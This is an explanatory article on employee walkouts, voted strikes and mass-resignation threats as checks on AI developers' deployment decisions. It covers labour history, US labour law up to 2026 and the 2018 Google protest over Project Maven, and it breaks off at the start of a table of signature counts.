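# Staff walkouts, mass resignation threats and voted strikes as checks on AI developers

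## How a walkout differs from a voted strike and from quitting

A walkout is a protest in which employees leave work together, usually for a few hours or a day, without a formal vote. A voted strike is a stoppage that workers approve beforehand in a ballot, usually run by a union, which then gives the employer notice. Since 2018, staff at the companies that build advanced AI systems have repeatedly used walkouts and similar protests, including petitions, refused assignments, office occupations and threats to quit together, but they have hardly ever held a voted strike. Often they objected to a customer, a contract or a decision by the company's leaders, and their complaint had little to do with pay.

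People use "walkout" loosely for strikes, resignation threats and other staff protests, and the two best-known cases fit the term badly. The 2018 protest at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, was a petition accompanied by some resignations. In November 2023 most of the staff of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, signed a letter threatening to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but they never left. The distinctions matter because they affect what an employer stands to lose, how fast it has to respond and whom it can negotiate with.

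### The forms of action

A wildcat strike is a stoppage by unionised workers without their union's authorisation. Journalists sometimes apply the phrase to any sudden stoppage, including those by workers who have no union, but US law treats the two situations differently. In a sit-in, protesters occupy the employer's premises and refuse to leave. In a sit-down strike, the older factory version, workers stop work but stay at their machines so that the employer cannot bring in replacements. In a sick-out, many employees report ill on the same day. Police officers, whom the law often bars from striking, have done this often enough that it is nicknamed the "blue flu".

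Mass resignation ends the employees' jobs. A threat of mass resignation is a statement, usually signed, that many of them will quit unless the employer meets a demand. The term "collective exit" covers both the threat and the act.

Three questions separate these forms. Did the workers vote? Did the employer have notice? Do the workers mean to come back?

| Form | Vote beforehand | Notice to the employer | Intention to return |
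|---|---|---|---|
| Voted strike | Yes, a counted ballot | Usually days or weeks | Yes, after a settlement |
| Wildcat strike | None that the union recognises | Little or none | Yes |
| Walkout | No | From none to a few days | Yes, often the same day |
| Sit-in or sit-down | Rarely | Usually none, since a warning lets the employer lock the doors | The protesters have not left |
| Sick-out | No | None | Yes, within days |
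| Threat of mass resignation | No, though anyone can count the signatures | Yes, the threat serves as notice | They stay if the employer gives way |
| Mass resignation | No | Whatever the contract requires | No |

The entries describe the usual case, and real actions don't always fit them. A signed open letter, for instance, lets management count supporters, much as a ballot does. But signatures are visible, whereas ballots are normally secret, so some people sign because their colleagues are watching and others hold back because their manager is. The signature count can therefore overstate or understate support.

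The intention to return probably matters most. Strikers want their jobs back on better terms, and the employer knows it, which is why so many strikes turn into contests of endurance. People who resign impose a permanent loss on the company, but they also give up their say in what it does.

### What a ballot and a notice do

The strike at General Motors in 1945–46 followed the formal procedure on a large scale. The United Automobile Workers (UAW) wanted a 30 percent wage rise, and on 22 September 1945 Walter Reuther, who ran the union's General Motors department, petitioned for a strike vote. *UAW Moves on Companies for 30% Increase* (Harvey, 1945) reported that the vote would take place after thirty days at 96 plants with more than 200,000 workers. Workers voted on 24 October. Unofficial returns ran from 70 to 90 percent in favour, according to a wire report reprinted in the Brooklyn Eagle's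 *October 25* (2023). Even then, union officials said they would not call a strike until they had tried every other remedy.

The United Auto Workers offered General Motors arbitration. When the company did not answer in time, a conference of delegates from the plants voted to strike. At 11 a.m. on 21 November 1945, over 175,000 people walked out, by Harvey's count in *Back the UAW to Victory!* (1945). The company had had sixty days' warning. The strike eventually involved 320,000 workers and lasted 113 days, according to the historian Timothy Minchin in *A Broad Battle*. It ended on 13 March 1946, after federal intervention, with a raise of 18.5 cents an hour.

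Those sixty days provided several things that an unannounced stoppage lacks. The vote showed how much support the strike had, which made it hard for General Motors to believe that Reuther spoke only for a noisy minority. It also committed those who had voted against striking. Unions enforce that commitment with their own rules. The first constitution of the United Rubber Workers, adopted in 1935, barred members from working for any company that the union had declared "in difficulty", and the union could fine, suspend or expel those who did. Both sides also had time to bargain while the plants were still running.

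Advance notice of a strike also helps the employer. A manufacturer can build up stock, finish urgent orders and prepare its case for the public. This is the main drawback of the formal process, and one reason workers may prefer to skip it when they have little time to act, such as when a contract is due to be signed on Friday.

Figures from the Second World War give some idea of how often a strike warning works without a strike. Under the War Labor Disputes Act, which Congress passed in June 1943, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union elections, ran all strike ballots. According to the board's account of the first year, published in TIME, it received 1,089 strike notices. The filers withdrew 688, and 232 led to votes. Only 64 of the votes led to strikes, or about one for every seventeen notices, even though 71 percent of the workers who voted had voted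 to interrupt war production. The board found that unions were using the ballots to push government agencies towards quicker and more favourable decisions, so for many of them the vote was a bargaining move from the start.

The procedure can't be credited with all of that restraint. A notice is easy to file, and some of the 688 were surely bluffs. Thousands of strikes also took place outside the procedure, compared with the few dozen that followed from it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3,322 strikes outside coal mining in 1943, involving almost 1.4 million workers. Most of the year's strikes were short, and a large majority were spontaneous stoppages without union authorisation.

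Unions still use strike votes to put pressure on employers. In August 2023 the UAW (2023) announced that members at Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, which had 150,000 union workers between them, had voted by an average of 97 percent to authorise a strike. The union noted that the vote did not guarantee a strike but gave its leaders the right to call one if the talks failed. They called one that year, and it lasted six weeks.

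### Stopping without a vote: Akron in 1936

The rubber factories of Akron, Ohio, offer the opposite case. On 27 January 1936 Firestone suspended Clayton Dicks, a union committeeman, for a week without pay, accusing him of knocking out a non-union man. The tire builders in his department stopped work but stayed at their machines, and said they would not restart until the company reinstated him. They held no ballot and gave no notice. Fifty-five hours later Firestone took Dicks back with half pay for the suspension, and gave the workers half pay for the time they had sat idle. Wilson (1936), in *Rebel Spirit Stirs Akron Gum Miners*, put the number involved at 2,000 and called the result a complete victory, which is a slight overstatement because the company gave only half pay.

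Workers at the other two big tire makers, Goodyear and B. F. Goodrich, copied the method within days. The underlying dispute at Goodyear was over hours. The company had introduced a six-hour day in the Depression to share out the available work, and now wanted to return to eight hours, which meant fewer jobs. On 14 February, the union organiser Rose Pesotta recalled, 137 tire builders sat down over the layoff of 70 workers, and Goodyear promptly fired them. The sit-down spread across departments and shifts. On the night of 18 February, after a union meeting of several hours, one member jumped on the stage, seized a flag and led the crowd to the plant gate in sub-zero cold. The strike that followed idled 14,000 workers for five weeks, according to the historian Daniel Nelson in *The CIO at Bay* (1984).

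On 19 February, the first full day of the strike, Goodyear's president, Paul Litchfield, addressed the workers' most serious grievances by agreeing to keep the six-hour day and drop a planned cut in piece rates. The strike continued for another month over whether Goodyear would recognise the union. Goodyear held out, and the settlement of 21 March spelled out concessions without formally recognising any union.

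Small sit-downs then became frequent. By 29 May Goodyear had counted nineteen in its Akron plants since the settlement, and it gave the outcome of seventeen. Seven ended in complete victory for the workers on the spot and three in compromise. Five stopped when managers promised to meet the union's committeemen promptly, and two achieved nothing. Goodyear compiled the list to complain, but it had little to gain from exaggerating how often it gave in. It said it had conceded to keep the peace and because production was at a peak.

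That is a remarkable record for stoppages without a vote, with two qualifications. Most of the demands were small enough for a manager to grant that afternoon, such as changes to a production quota or the speed of a new machine, or pay for time lost in the last sit-down. Also, a company with full order books loses money every hour that a department is stopped. Neither condition necessarily holds when engineers ask a company to give up a large contract.

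The obvious advantages were speed and surprise. A stoppage without a union behind it also leaves the employer with no organisation to sue and no union funds to claim. The disadvantages appear when the dispute drags on. Nobody has proved how many people support the action. There is also no strike fund. The Rubber Workers were almost penniless in early 1936, and the Goodyear strikers depended on money and organisers from the Committee for Industrial Organization, a new national alliance of unions. No one clearly has authority to settle, either. If one department goes back to work on agreed terms, another can sit down the next morning over something else, and an employer who expects that has less reason to make concessions. Nelson counts more than sixty sit-downs in the rubber factories between March and December 1936, and union officials opposed them with increasing vigour because they feared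 that discipline would collapse.

Sit-down strikes spread anyway. American workers staged about 583 lasting at least a day between 1936 and 1939, according to Pope's *Worker Lawmaking, Sit-Down Strikes, and the Shaping of American Industrial Relations, 1935-1958* (2006). In 1939 the Supreme Court ruled that employers could fire the participants.

### How spontaneous is a spontaneous stoppage?

The Akron actions are known for their spontaneity, and nobody scheduled the march to the gate, but the workers' ability to act at short notice had taken years to build. Nelson notes in *Goodyear Strike* that the Goodyear local had prepared for a major strike a year earlier and then backed down. Most of its members had since stopped paying dues, but its leaders and plans remained. By 20 February the leaders had opened a headquarters and a dining hall, recruited picket teams, appealed for funds and arranged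 relief for families in need.

The sit-downs in Akron's rubber industry in the 1930s also drew on existing organization. In the spring of 1934, 85 percent of the city's rubber workers belonged to a union. That June, activists at a smaller firm, General Tire, staged the city's first important sit-down, which they had planned and rehearsed. Even before the unions arrived, tire builders had informally agreed to limit how many tires each man made, and had enforced the limits on one another through social pressure and slowdowns. When Firestone's tire builders stopped work in 1936, they already had a committeeman to defend and colleagues whose behaviour they could predict.

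When several hundred employees of a technology company appear to organize a protest overnight, they may well have found each other earlier through a petition, a mailing list or a previous dispute. At a company with none of these, employees may be quiet simply because they don't know who else would join.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Most writers on the subject use terms from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they deal with gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, as when a customer changes brands or an employee resigns. Or they can stay and try to change it through complaint, argument or protest, which he called voice. Economists had concentrated on exit. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a later discussion of the theory, illustrates voice with an example about car buyers. People who worry that a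 manufacturer sells dangerous vehicles can individually switch to another make, or they can join together and press the management to build safer ones.

Loyalty, the third term, is an attachment that keeps people in an organisation when they could leave, which gives voice time to work. A complaint carries more weight if the person making it could plausibly leave. But where leaving is very easy, the people who care most tend to go first, and they are the ones who would have used voice best.

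Hirschman later thought he had undervalued voice. In an article also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he recalled having treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice, except where loyalty is present, and voice as requiring much time and effort. He now described situations in which that effort becomes a benefit, because people can value taking part for its own sake. This helps explain why colleagues can come back exhilarated from a protest, and why people join actions that are unlikely to succeed.

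Strikes and walkouts combine voice with a temporary exit. A threat of mass resignation is also voice until the signatories leave. Their departure is plain exit, and they lose their bargaining power unless the company is desperate enough to ask them back.

Akron fits the theory rather well. In the 1920s, by Nelson's figures, resignations and dismissals at Goodyear in a typical year came to between 45 and 55 percent of the workforce. By 1935 the figure was 4.6 percent. The sit-downs came when exit was almost impossible because workers had nowhere else to go. The company also had an official channel for voice, a company union called the Industrial Assembly, which had led the protests against the longer day. Litchfield went ahead with it anyway. He backed down only after the workers had shut the plant, and announced it in a statement to the Assembly.

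Sought-after AI researchers are in nearly the reverse position, since competitors will hire them. This makes their threats to leave believable, but it also makes it easy for each unhappy researcher to leave alone. A series of quiet departures puts far less pressure on a company than the same number of people leaving together.

### What counts as a check

A deployment decision is a developer's choice to release a model, sell it to a customer or permit a particular use of it. A check is anything outside management's will that can delay, change or stop (veto) such a decision. Delay is the weakest of the three, though it can matter a great deal if a board, a court or a legislature uses the time. A changed decision goes ahead on different terms, for example with some uses excluded.

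By this standard, a strike can succeed without being a check. The General Motors strikers won their raise, but the union had also called on the company to open its books and to raise wages without raising car prices. General Motors refused to open its books and defended its right to manage. When the union argued for smaller cars in the 1950s, the carmakers told it to stay out of managerial decisions. Deciding which customers may use an AI model is the kind of decision that General Motors defended most strongly as its own. The Goodyear strikers did stop management from returning to the eight-hour day, but that decision was about their own working conditions.

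Seven questions make it possible to compare the cases.

1. What did the staff demand? It may concern their own treatment, a single contract or a general policy, and an employer can grant some of these much more cheaply than others.
2. What method did they use, and did they carry it out or only threaten it?
3. What share of the staff took part? A small group that the company cannot replace may count for more than a large one that it can.
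4. How much notice did management have, and what did it do with the time?
5. What did the company stand to lose, and how soon? Goodyear gave way quickly in a season of peak production.
6. What happened to the decision: delay, change, veto or nothing? Managers reverse themselves for other reasons too, so the order of events needs checking before the staff get the credit.
7. How long did the result last? A concession without a contract depends on the workers' ability to stop work again, and Goodyear did not sign a contract with the union until 1941, after Litchfield had retired from the presidency.

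## What US law protects when staff stop work without notice

Private employers in the United States can generally dismiss people for any reason that no law forbids. When staff stop work together, the law most likely to protect them from dismissal is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. Section 7 of the Act gives employees the right to form unions, to bargain collectively and to engage in other "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". Concerted activity means employees acting together over their working conditions, with or without a union. If a company fires them for it, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) can order it to reinstate them and make up their lost pay.

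Staff whose stoppage falls outside Section 7 have usually committed no offence, but the company may fire them, as it may anyone who leaves work without permission. Whistleblower laws are separate and cover the reporting of wrongdoing.

The law protects employees only if they act together. During the Covid-19 pandemic, one employee lost their job after telling a supervisor that they would feel safe returning only if the employer changed its policies. According to Management Memo's *NLRB's Division of Advice Concludes That Employee's COVID-19 Policy Complaints*, the Board's lawyers declined to help because they saw no evidence that the employee had involved colleagues. A researcher who walks out alone over a model release would have the same problem.

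### The cold machine shop in Baltimore

The leading case on unannounced walkouts began on 5 January 1959 at the Washington Aluminum Company. The furnace that heated the machine shop had broken down overnight, the shop had no insulation, and the day's high outside was 22 degrees Fahrenheit (about −6 °C). Several of the eight machinists on the day shift had complained about the cold before. The foreman saw some of them huddled together and remarked that if they had any guts they would go home. A machinist named Caron repeated this to the others and said he was leaving. After a short discussion, six men left with him, minutes after the 7:30 buzzer. The foreman persuaded the eighth to stay. One of the men later testified that they hoped their leaving might get some heat into the plant. By 9 o'clock, the company's president had ordered all seven dismissed.

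The Board ordered the company to reinstate the seven men. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the order because the men had left without first making a demand that the company could grant to avoid the stoppage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–0. Justice Black (1962), in *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co*, reasoned that Section 7's wording covers action before, after or at the same time as a demand. The men had no union, representative or grievance procedure, so they had to speak for themselves as best they could. People in their position could hardly have used the right if the law had required a formal demand first.

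The company also argued that the walkout could achieve nothing because it was already trying to repair the furnace. Black answered that this might make the walkout unwise, but that whether a stoppage is wise does not affect whether a labour dispute exists. The company's other argument was that the workers had broken a rule against leaving work without the foreman's permission. Black did not accept this as grounds for dismissal, because any employer could then ban every stoppage by adopting such a rule.

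He also listed what the Act does not protect: concerted action that is unlawful, violent or in breach of contract, and action so disloyal that it is "indefensible". The last exception comes from a 1953 case about television technicians in North Carolina, who handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their dispute with the station. Engineers who tell reporters that their employer's model is shoddy, but say nothing about their working conditions, risk losing protection for the same reason.

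The machinists won, but more than three years after losing their jobs. The ruling also settled whether the company had to bargain with a union, because the union's majority in an election held after the firings depended on the votes of four of the fired men.

### Ballots and notice

US law generally does not require private-sector workers to vote before they strike. When unions hold a vote, it is usually because their own rules require one. In *Borg-Warner* (1958), an employer insisted on a contract clause requiring employees to vote on its final offer before any strike. The Supreme Court held that the employer could propose the clause but could not refuse to sign a contract without it. Open Casebook's *Subjects of Bargaining* treats the case as the origin of the distinction between subjects the parties must bargain over and subjects they may choose to bargain over.

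The duty to give notice falls mainly on unions that already have a contract. According to the NLRB's *NLRA and the Right to Strike*, a union that wants to end or change its contract must first give written notice to the employer and to government mediators. Workers who strike without this notice can lose their status as employees. Staff with no union and no contract have no such duty, so at an AI developer their legal difficulty is more likely to come from the subject of their protest than from the lack of notice.

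### Whose working lives is the protest about?

The words "mutual aid or protection" cover more than wages and heating. In *Eastex, Inc. v. NLRB* (1978), a union wanted to hand out a four-part newsletter at a company's plant. One part urged employees to write to their legislators against a "right-to-work" provision in the state constitution, and another criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The company refused permission because it saw no connection between those parts and the union's business. The Supreme Court sided with the union, holding that employees may try to improve their lot through legislatures and courts as well as by confronting their employer, and that they may act in support of people who work elsewhere.

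The Court also said that at some point an activity's connection to employees' interests as employees becomes too "attenuated" for the Act to cover it, and left the Board to find that point case by case. In a footnote, it added that the permissible form of a protest may depend on its object. A leaflet about something the employer cannot control might be acceptable where a strike over the same thing would not be.

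The Board's lawyers have read that footnote in opposite ways. OnLabor's *The Surprising and Unintended Expansion of Mutual Aid and Protection Under Trump* compares their advice on the "Day Without Immigrants" stoppages, in which people stayed away from work to protest against immigration policy. In 2006 the lawyers found such a stoppage unprotected. In 2017 they found one protected because employers could address the complaint, for example by promising not to call immigration officers. This reasoning should help AI staff, since a developer has complete control over whether it releases a model, but it doesn't show that the release concerns their own working lives.

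The law mostly favours management on that question. In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981), a cleaning company had given up an unprofitable contract with a Brooklyn nursing home and dismissed about 35 workers, who had recently voted for a union. The union wanted to negotiate over the decision. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over the decision's effects, such as severance pay, but not over the decision itself. It said that choices about advertising, financing and "product type and design" have only an indirect impact on the employment relationship, unlike work rules, production quotas and the order of layoffs. It also wrote that Congress had not expected a union to become "an equal partner in the running of the business enterprise".

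The 1981 ruling is about what employers must negotiate, and a protest can be lawful even where the employer has no duty to discuss the subject. But the ruling limits what staff would gain by forming a union. A recognised union could ask for a say over model releases, and the company could agree in a contract. If the company refused, the union could not lawfully insist on the demand to the point of deadlock, which probably rules out a strike over it.

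A dispute at a newspaper comes closer to a protest over a model release. In 2006 staff at the Santa Barbara News-Press fought its owner for control of what the paper printed, and the owner fired some of them. The Board ruled for the employees, but in *Ampersand Publishing v. NLRB* a federal appeals court threw out the ruling. Judge Williams (2012) wrote that the Act did not protect most of what they had done. Labor Relations Update's *Court of Appeals Rules Employee Efforts to Take Over Editorial Control* (2012) summarises the decision as allowing staff to ask for editorial control but not to take action to enforce the demand. The judges relied partly on the owner's freedom of the press. A software company may not have the same defence, so the case is useful only as an analogy.

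In July 2026 the Board's lawyers applied these ideas to Microsoft's firing of two employees and concluded that it was lawful (NLRB, *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)*, 2026). The employees had organised a walkout, vigil and fundraiser on the company's campus in 2024 to protest against its cloud contracts with the Israeli government, and Microsoft fired them after they refused to move the event to public property nearby. The lawyers based their conclusion on the purpose of the event. The invitation linked to a toolkit, which linked to a months-old petition, and one of the petition's demands concerned the safety and free speech of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff and their allies. The lawyers thought this connection was too thin to make better working conditions an aim of the protest.

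The employees had also argued that the contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation, which would hurt its profits and therefore their pay. The lawyers rejected this as too remote, and added that efforts to change a business's direction or influence its product fall outside Section 7, even when they might affect its finances. A walkout over a model release comes very close to fitting that description.

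### Who counts as an employee

Some of the people best placed to object to a release have no rights under Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act. Congress excluded supervisors from the Act in 1947. A supervisor is anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other staff, or whose recommendations on these decisions carry real weight. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Supreme Court also excluded managerial employees, who shape the employer's policies and put them into effect.

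The National Labor Relations Act covers professional employees, so an ordinary research engineer is covered, however well paid. A research lead who decides whom to hire and what they work on probably isn't, and a member of a committee that decides whether a model is safe to release may not be either. The exclusions depend on actual duties, not job titles, so a "manager" who manages nobody may still be covered. People with more say over a deployment decision are still likely to have less protection if they walk out over it.

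### How a lawful protest can lose its protection

An employer may not fire people for a protected strike, but it may be able to replace them. In *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), the Supreme Court remarked that a company may hire new workers to keep its business going during a strike and need not dismiss them when the strikers want to return. This rule applies to strikes for better pay, hours or conditions. If people strike over an employer's breach of the National Labor Relations Act, they get their jobs back even if the company has to let the replacements go, according to the NLRB. The threat of replacement does little to deter a walkout that ends the same afternoon but would matter more in a stoppage lasting weeks, though a developer would struggle to replace experienced researchers.

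Several short stoppages can be riskier than one long one. The Board has held that the Act does not protect a plan to strike, return to work and strike again. *Fair Responses to Unfair Labor Practices*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, observes that courts become more sceptical the further a stoppage departs from the traditional strike. Staff who walked out every Friday until their company dropped a customer would face this problem as well as the one about purpose.

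Workers who occupy their employer's premises lose legal protection. In *NLRB v. Fansteel Metallurgical Corporation* (1939), the Supreme Court held that the Board could not order a company to rehire workers it had fired for occupying two of its factory buildings in Illinois, even though the company had itself broken the law in its dealings with the union. The Google employees who lost their jobs after a 2024 sit-in had also stayed in their workplace, unlike the Baltimore machinists, who had left theirs.

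Union members can have less freedom to act suddenly than people with no union. Many contracts contain a no-strike clause, and an employer may generally dismiss those who break one. Even without such a clause, a group that bypasses its own union may lose legal protection. In *Emporium Capwell* (1975), some Black employees of a San Francisco department store thought their union's grievance procedure dealt with racial discrimination too slowly. They picketed the store and demanded to negotiate directly with its president, and the store fired two of them. The Supreme Court held that Section 7 did not protect them, because the union had the exclusive right to bargain for the whole workforce. They had not stopped work, but the reasoning applies at least as strongly to a wildcat strike over a demand that the union has not adopted.

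### When a sudden stoppage puts others in danger

Section 8(g) of the Act requires a union to give a hospital or similar institution at least ten days' written notice before striking or picketing, according to Justia's *Labor Strikes & Workers' Legal Rights*. Congress added the rule in 1974. The Massachusetts Nurses Association, a union, tells its members that the notice protects patients by giving the hospital time to prepare and perhaps to settle. Congress has written no such rule for AI developers, although some of their systems now run in hospitals.

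All strikers must take reasonable precautions to protect the employer's property from foreseeable and imminent danger caused by a sudden stoppage. In *Glacier Northwest v. Teamsters* (2023), the company said that its drivers had struck while their trucks were full of wet concrete, which would harden and wreck the trucks unless someone emptied them quickly. At least sixteen drivers brought loaded trucks back, and some left them without telling anyone. The company saved the trucks but lost the concrete. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the company could sue the union for damages in state court. The union had created the danger by calling the strike after loading had begun, and the fact that the concrete was perishable would not have decided the case by itself.

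Most AI researchers could stop work without endangering anything, since a training run can continue unattended or resume from a saved copy. An engineer who left in the middle of containing a security breach would be closer to the concrete drivers, as would a whole team that stopped monitoring a live system for attacks without handing over the job. Such staff can reduce the risk by putting the system in a safe state and saying that they are leaving, and they lose very little of the surprise by doing so.

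Section 502 covers danger to the workers themselves. If employees stop work in good faith because conditions at their workplace are abnormally dangerous, the law does not treat the stoppage as a strike, so a no-strike clause does not forbid it. The NLRB gives the example of defective ventilation in a spray-painting shop. In *Gateway Coal* (1974), the Supreme Court required objective evidence of the danger as well as sincere fear.

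Section 502 almost certainly does not cover researchers who stop work because they believe that a model could cause a catastrophe. The danger has to be in the working conditions at their workplace, and a risk that the model poses to the world at large does not become a workplace hazard just because its developers are also exposed to it.

### The labour board in 2025 and 2026

The Board's politics affect these protections. The Board decides cases, while a separately appointed General Counsel decides which ones to bring. Decker (2026) notes in *September 4, 2026* that the Microsoft advice is not binding because it came from the General Counsel's office. But if that office refuses to bring a case, employees have no other way to pursue it under this Act, because they cannot take a Section 7 claim to court themselves.

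The Board's General Counsels have disagreed about what the law protects. Under the first Trump administration, the Board's lawyers found that Google employees who opposed the company's work with the US border agency had no protection. In 2021 the acting General Counsel, Peter Sung Ohr, reversed that position and wrote that Google had "arguably violated" the law by firing three of them, according to Bloomberg's *Biden Labor Board Counsel Revives Google Illegal Firing Claims*. Google settled with four former engineers in March 2022 on undisclosed terms, as Masmoudi (2022) reported in *Today's News & Commentary*, so the Board never ruled on his position. One of the four, Kathryn Spiers, complained that Google could fire anyone it liked if it was willing to fight in court.

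For most of 2025 the National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases, because President Trump had dismissed a member in January and left it without a quorum. It had regained a quorum by the time Jackson Lewis published *Top Five Labor Law Developments For January 2026* (2026). *Republicans install anti-worker majority on NLRB* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the Senate voted 51 to 47 in August 2026 to confirm James Macy and reconfirm David Prouty. Macy became the Board's third Republican member, and by tradition the Board overturns a precedent only with three votes. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reported the first reversal, which removed some of the leeway workers had for angry outbursts during protected activity.

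*Home Depot* (2024) is the most important precedent for protests over deployment decisions. An employee had refused to remove the letters "BLM", for Black Lives Matter, from a work apron, and the National Labor Relations Board found the refusal protected because it grew out of group complaints about racism at that store. The Board held that improving working conditions need only be one objective of a protest, even if others predominate. An appeals court refused to enforce the order in 2025, but on other grounds. Crystal Carey, the Board's current General Counsel, will ask it to overturn the decision, according to Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest?* (2026).

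The Board has already taken a cautious line. In a 2026 case about Whole Foods, it upheld a ban on Black Lives Matter clothing at work. Morgan Lewis told employers in *NLRB Holds Whole Foods Lawfully Prohibited Employees from Wearing Black Lives Matter* (2026) that the decision means a social or political message is not automatically protected. The lawyer Hugh Murray raised the possibility in McCarter's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest* that a future Board could move back the other way.

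### One engineer, three walkouts

Suppose an engineer works for a US developer that has no union. Nobody reports to her and she has no say in company policy. One morning, without advance notice or a vote, she and five colleagues save their work, tell their manager they are leaving, and go home. When they return the next day, the company fires all six.

**Unsafe working conditions.** If they left because coolant was leaking in the hardware laboratory where they work, the Act protects them, even if a repair crew was already on its way or company rules required permission to leave. Their case closely resembles that of the Baltimore machinists. The Board could order reinstatement and back pay, although that might take years.

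Staff who walk out because their company agreed to supply software for choosing military targets are not protected on the General Counsel's current reading of the law. Adding a line about pay to their statement would not change this, since the *Ampersand* court warned against using a protected goal as cover for an unprotected one. They would have a better case if they were really protesting their own treatment, for instance if managers had started disciplining people who discussed the contract at lunch.

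**A model release.** The law is unsettled here. If the employees object only that the model is dangerous to the public, the reasoning in the Microsoft advice applies and they would probably lose. But suppose the company had cut safety testing from six weeks to one to meet a launch date, and the six employees were the testers, working nights to finish. Hours and workload are working conditions, so under *Home Depot* the employees could be protected even if they cared more about the public's safety than their own hours. They would need evidence from before the walkout that the hours were part of the complaint, because the lawyers in the Microsoft matter looked closely at the wording of the invitation. They would also need *Home Depot* to still be good law when the Board reached their case, and a General Counsel willing to bring it.

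## The 2018 Google protest against Project Maven

Project Maven began in April 2017, when the Pentagon set up a team to speed up its use of machine learning. The Pentagon's drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, so the team's first task was to have software review some of it. The software was meant to pick out vehicles and other objects and sort them into as many as 38 categories. It also let the military track individuals as they came and went. Conger and Cameron first made Google's role public in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, which reported that the military had been using the software against the Islamic State since December 2017.

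Google had joined Project Maven in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company. Subcontracting kept Google's name out of sight, and the terms ruled out press releases unless both sides agreed. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes the internal discussion. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues that the deal was "red meat to the media". Aileen Black, who worked in defence sales, predicted that the news would get out eventually and asked whether Google should release it on its own terms, but Google did not.

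Google maintained that the work was for "non-offensive uses only". The software flagged images for a person to review, ran on unclassified data, and used TensorFlow, a machine-learning toolkit that Google gives away. But *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) pointed out that some drones rely on this kind of analysis to identify people for missile strikes. Google staff also visited an Air Force base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the product, and its engineers kept working with the military to improve it. Employees could try to end this engineering help, even though they could not stop the Pentagon from downloading TensorFlow.

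### How the staff found out

A few employees objected as soon as Google signed the Maven contract. One of the campaign's organisers, using the pseudonym Kim, later told the writer Ben Tarnoff that at least a dozen teams knew about Maven by January 2018. Objectors from several parts of the company took their concerns to Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, and to the human resources and ethics compliance teams, which dismissed the concerns. The group then described the project on Google's internal social network. By late February people were discussing it across the company, and Gizmodo reported the story about a week later.

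Such an argument was unusually easy to start at Google because its staff, like the rubber workers of Akron, already had habits and contacts to draw on. They were used to criticising company decisions openly. In 2013 several engineers had threatened to resign over allegations that Google had helped with government surveillance, and the executive they confronted, Urs Hölzle, had voiced his support. Kim also traced the campaign to a December 2016 pledge by more than 3,000 technology workers not to build databases that identified people by race, religion or national origin.

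The people who wrote the internal post helped write an open letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. The letter opened with "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war" and demanded that Google pull out of Maven and announce a policy of never building "warfare technology".

By Kim's account, only about a hundred people signed on the first night, but the total reached a thousand within a day. A company-wide meeting happened to fall that day. One woman there said she had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work, and asked what voice staff had apart from the question session. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, replied, roughly, that being able to ask was their voice, and that very few companies would offer it. Kim thought the answer was true and helped the campaign enormously. Another five or six hundred people signed that day, and a thousand more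 the next.

*Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported on 4 April that the letter had more than 3,100 signatures, including those of dozens of senior engineers. A Google spokesman said that most people had signed before the company had a chance to explain the project (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *'The business of war'*). This was a fair point about the early signatures, but the total then rose by nearly half in two months while executives were explaining the project at length. They held three two-hour meetings, one each for the American, European and Asian offices, all open to everyone in the company.

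Employees also submitted questions about Maven to every all-hands meeting and voted them up so that executives had to answer. One group made jokes about the project every day on Google's internal meme generator. According to Kim, management began to use the memes to gauge how much people were talking about Maven.

### Resignations, and a letter from outside

In mid-May, Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven. Some thought people, rather than algorithms, should do potentially lethal work. Others were angrier about how executives had handled the objections. One said they could not in good faith recommend that anyone join Google and had begun to wonder why they were still there.

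Gizmodo described these as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision, though "mass" is a loose description. The employees left on different days (Tyler Breisacher, a software developer, had left in April), and they are not known to have threatened beforehand to quit together. In Hirschman's terms this was mostly individual exit. But many of them wrote down their reasons, and colleagues circulated the accounts in an internal document, so the people who stayed could also use them in their own arguments.

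In the same week, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an organisation founded by researchers worried about autonomous weapons, published *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, an open letter from academics. In it, Peter Asaro, Lilly Irani and Lucy Suchman argued that commanders who trusted object recognition would be tempted to reduce or remove human review, and that drones might then kill without meaningful human control. They asked Google to end the contract and support a ban on autonomous weapons. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, and Terry Winograd, who had advised Google's co-founder Larry Page at Stanford.

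Published counts of the academics and staff differ mostly because they were made on different dates. The number of academics grew quickly: Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* reported more than 90 at the launch, and The Register's *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract after employees resign* (2018) reported nearly 300 on 15 May. Reuters' *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018) gives the highest precise figures for staff.

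| Date in 2018 | Staff signatures | Resignations | Academics' signatures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April | Over 3,100 | | | Shane and Wakabayashi |
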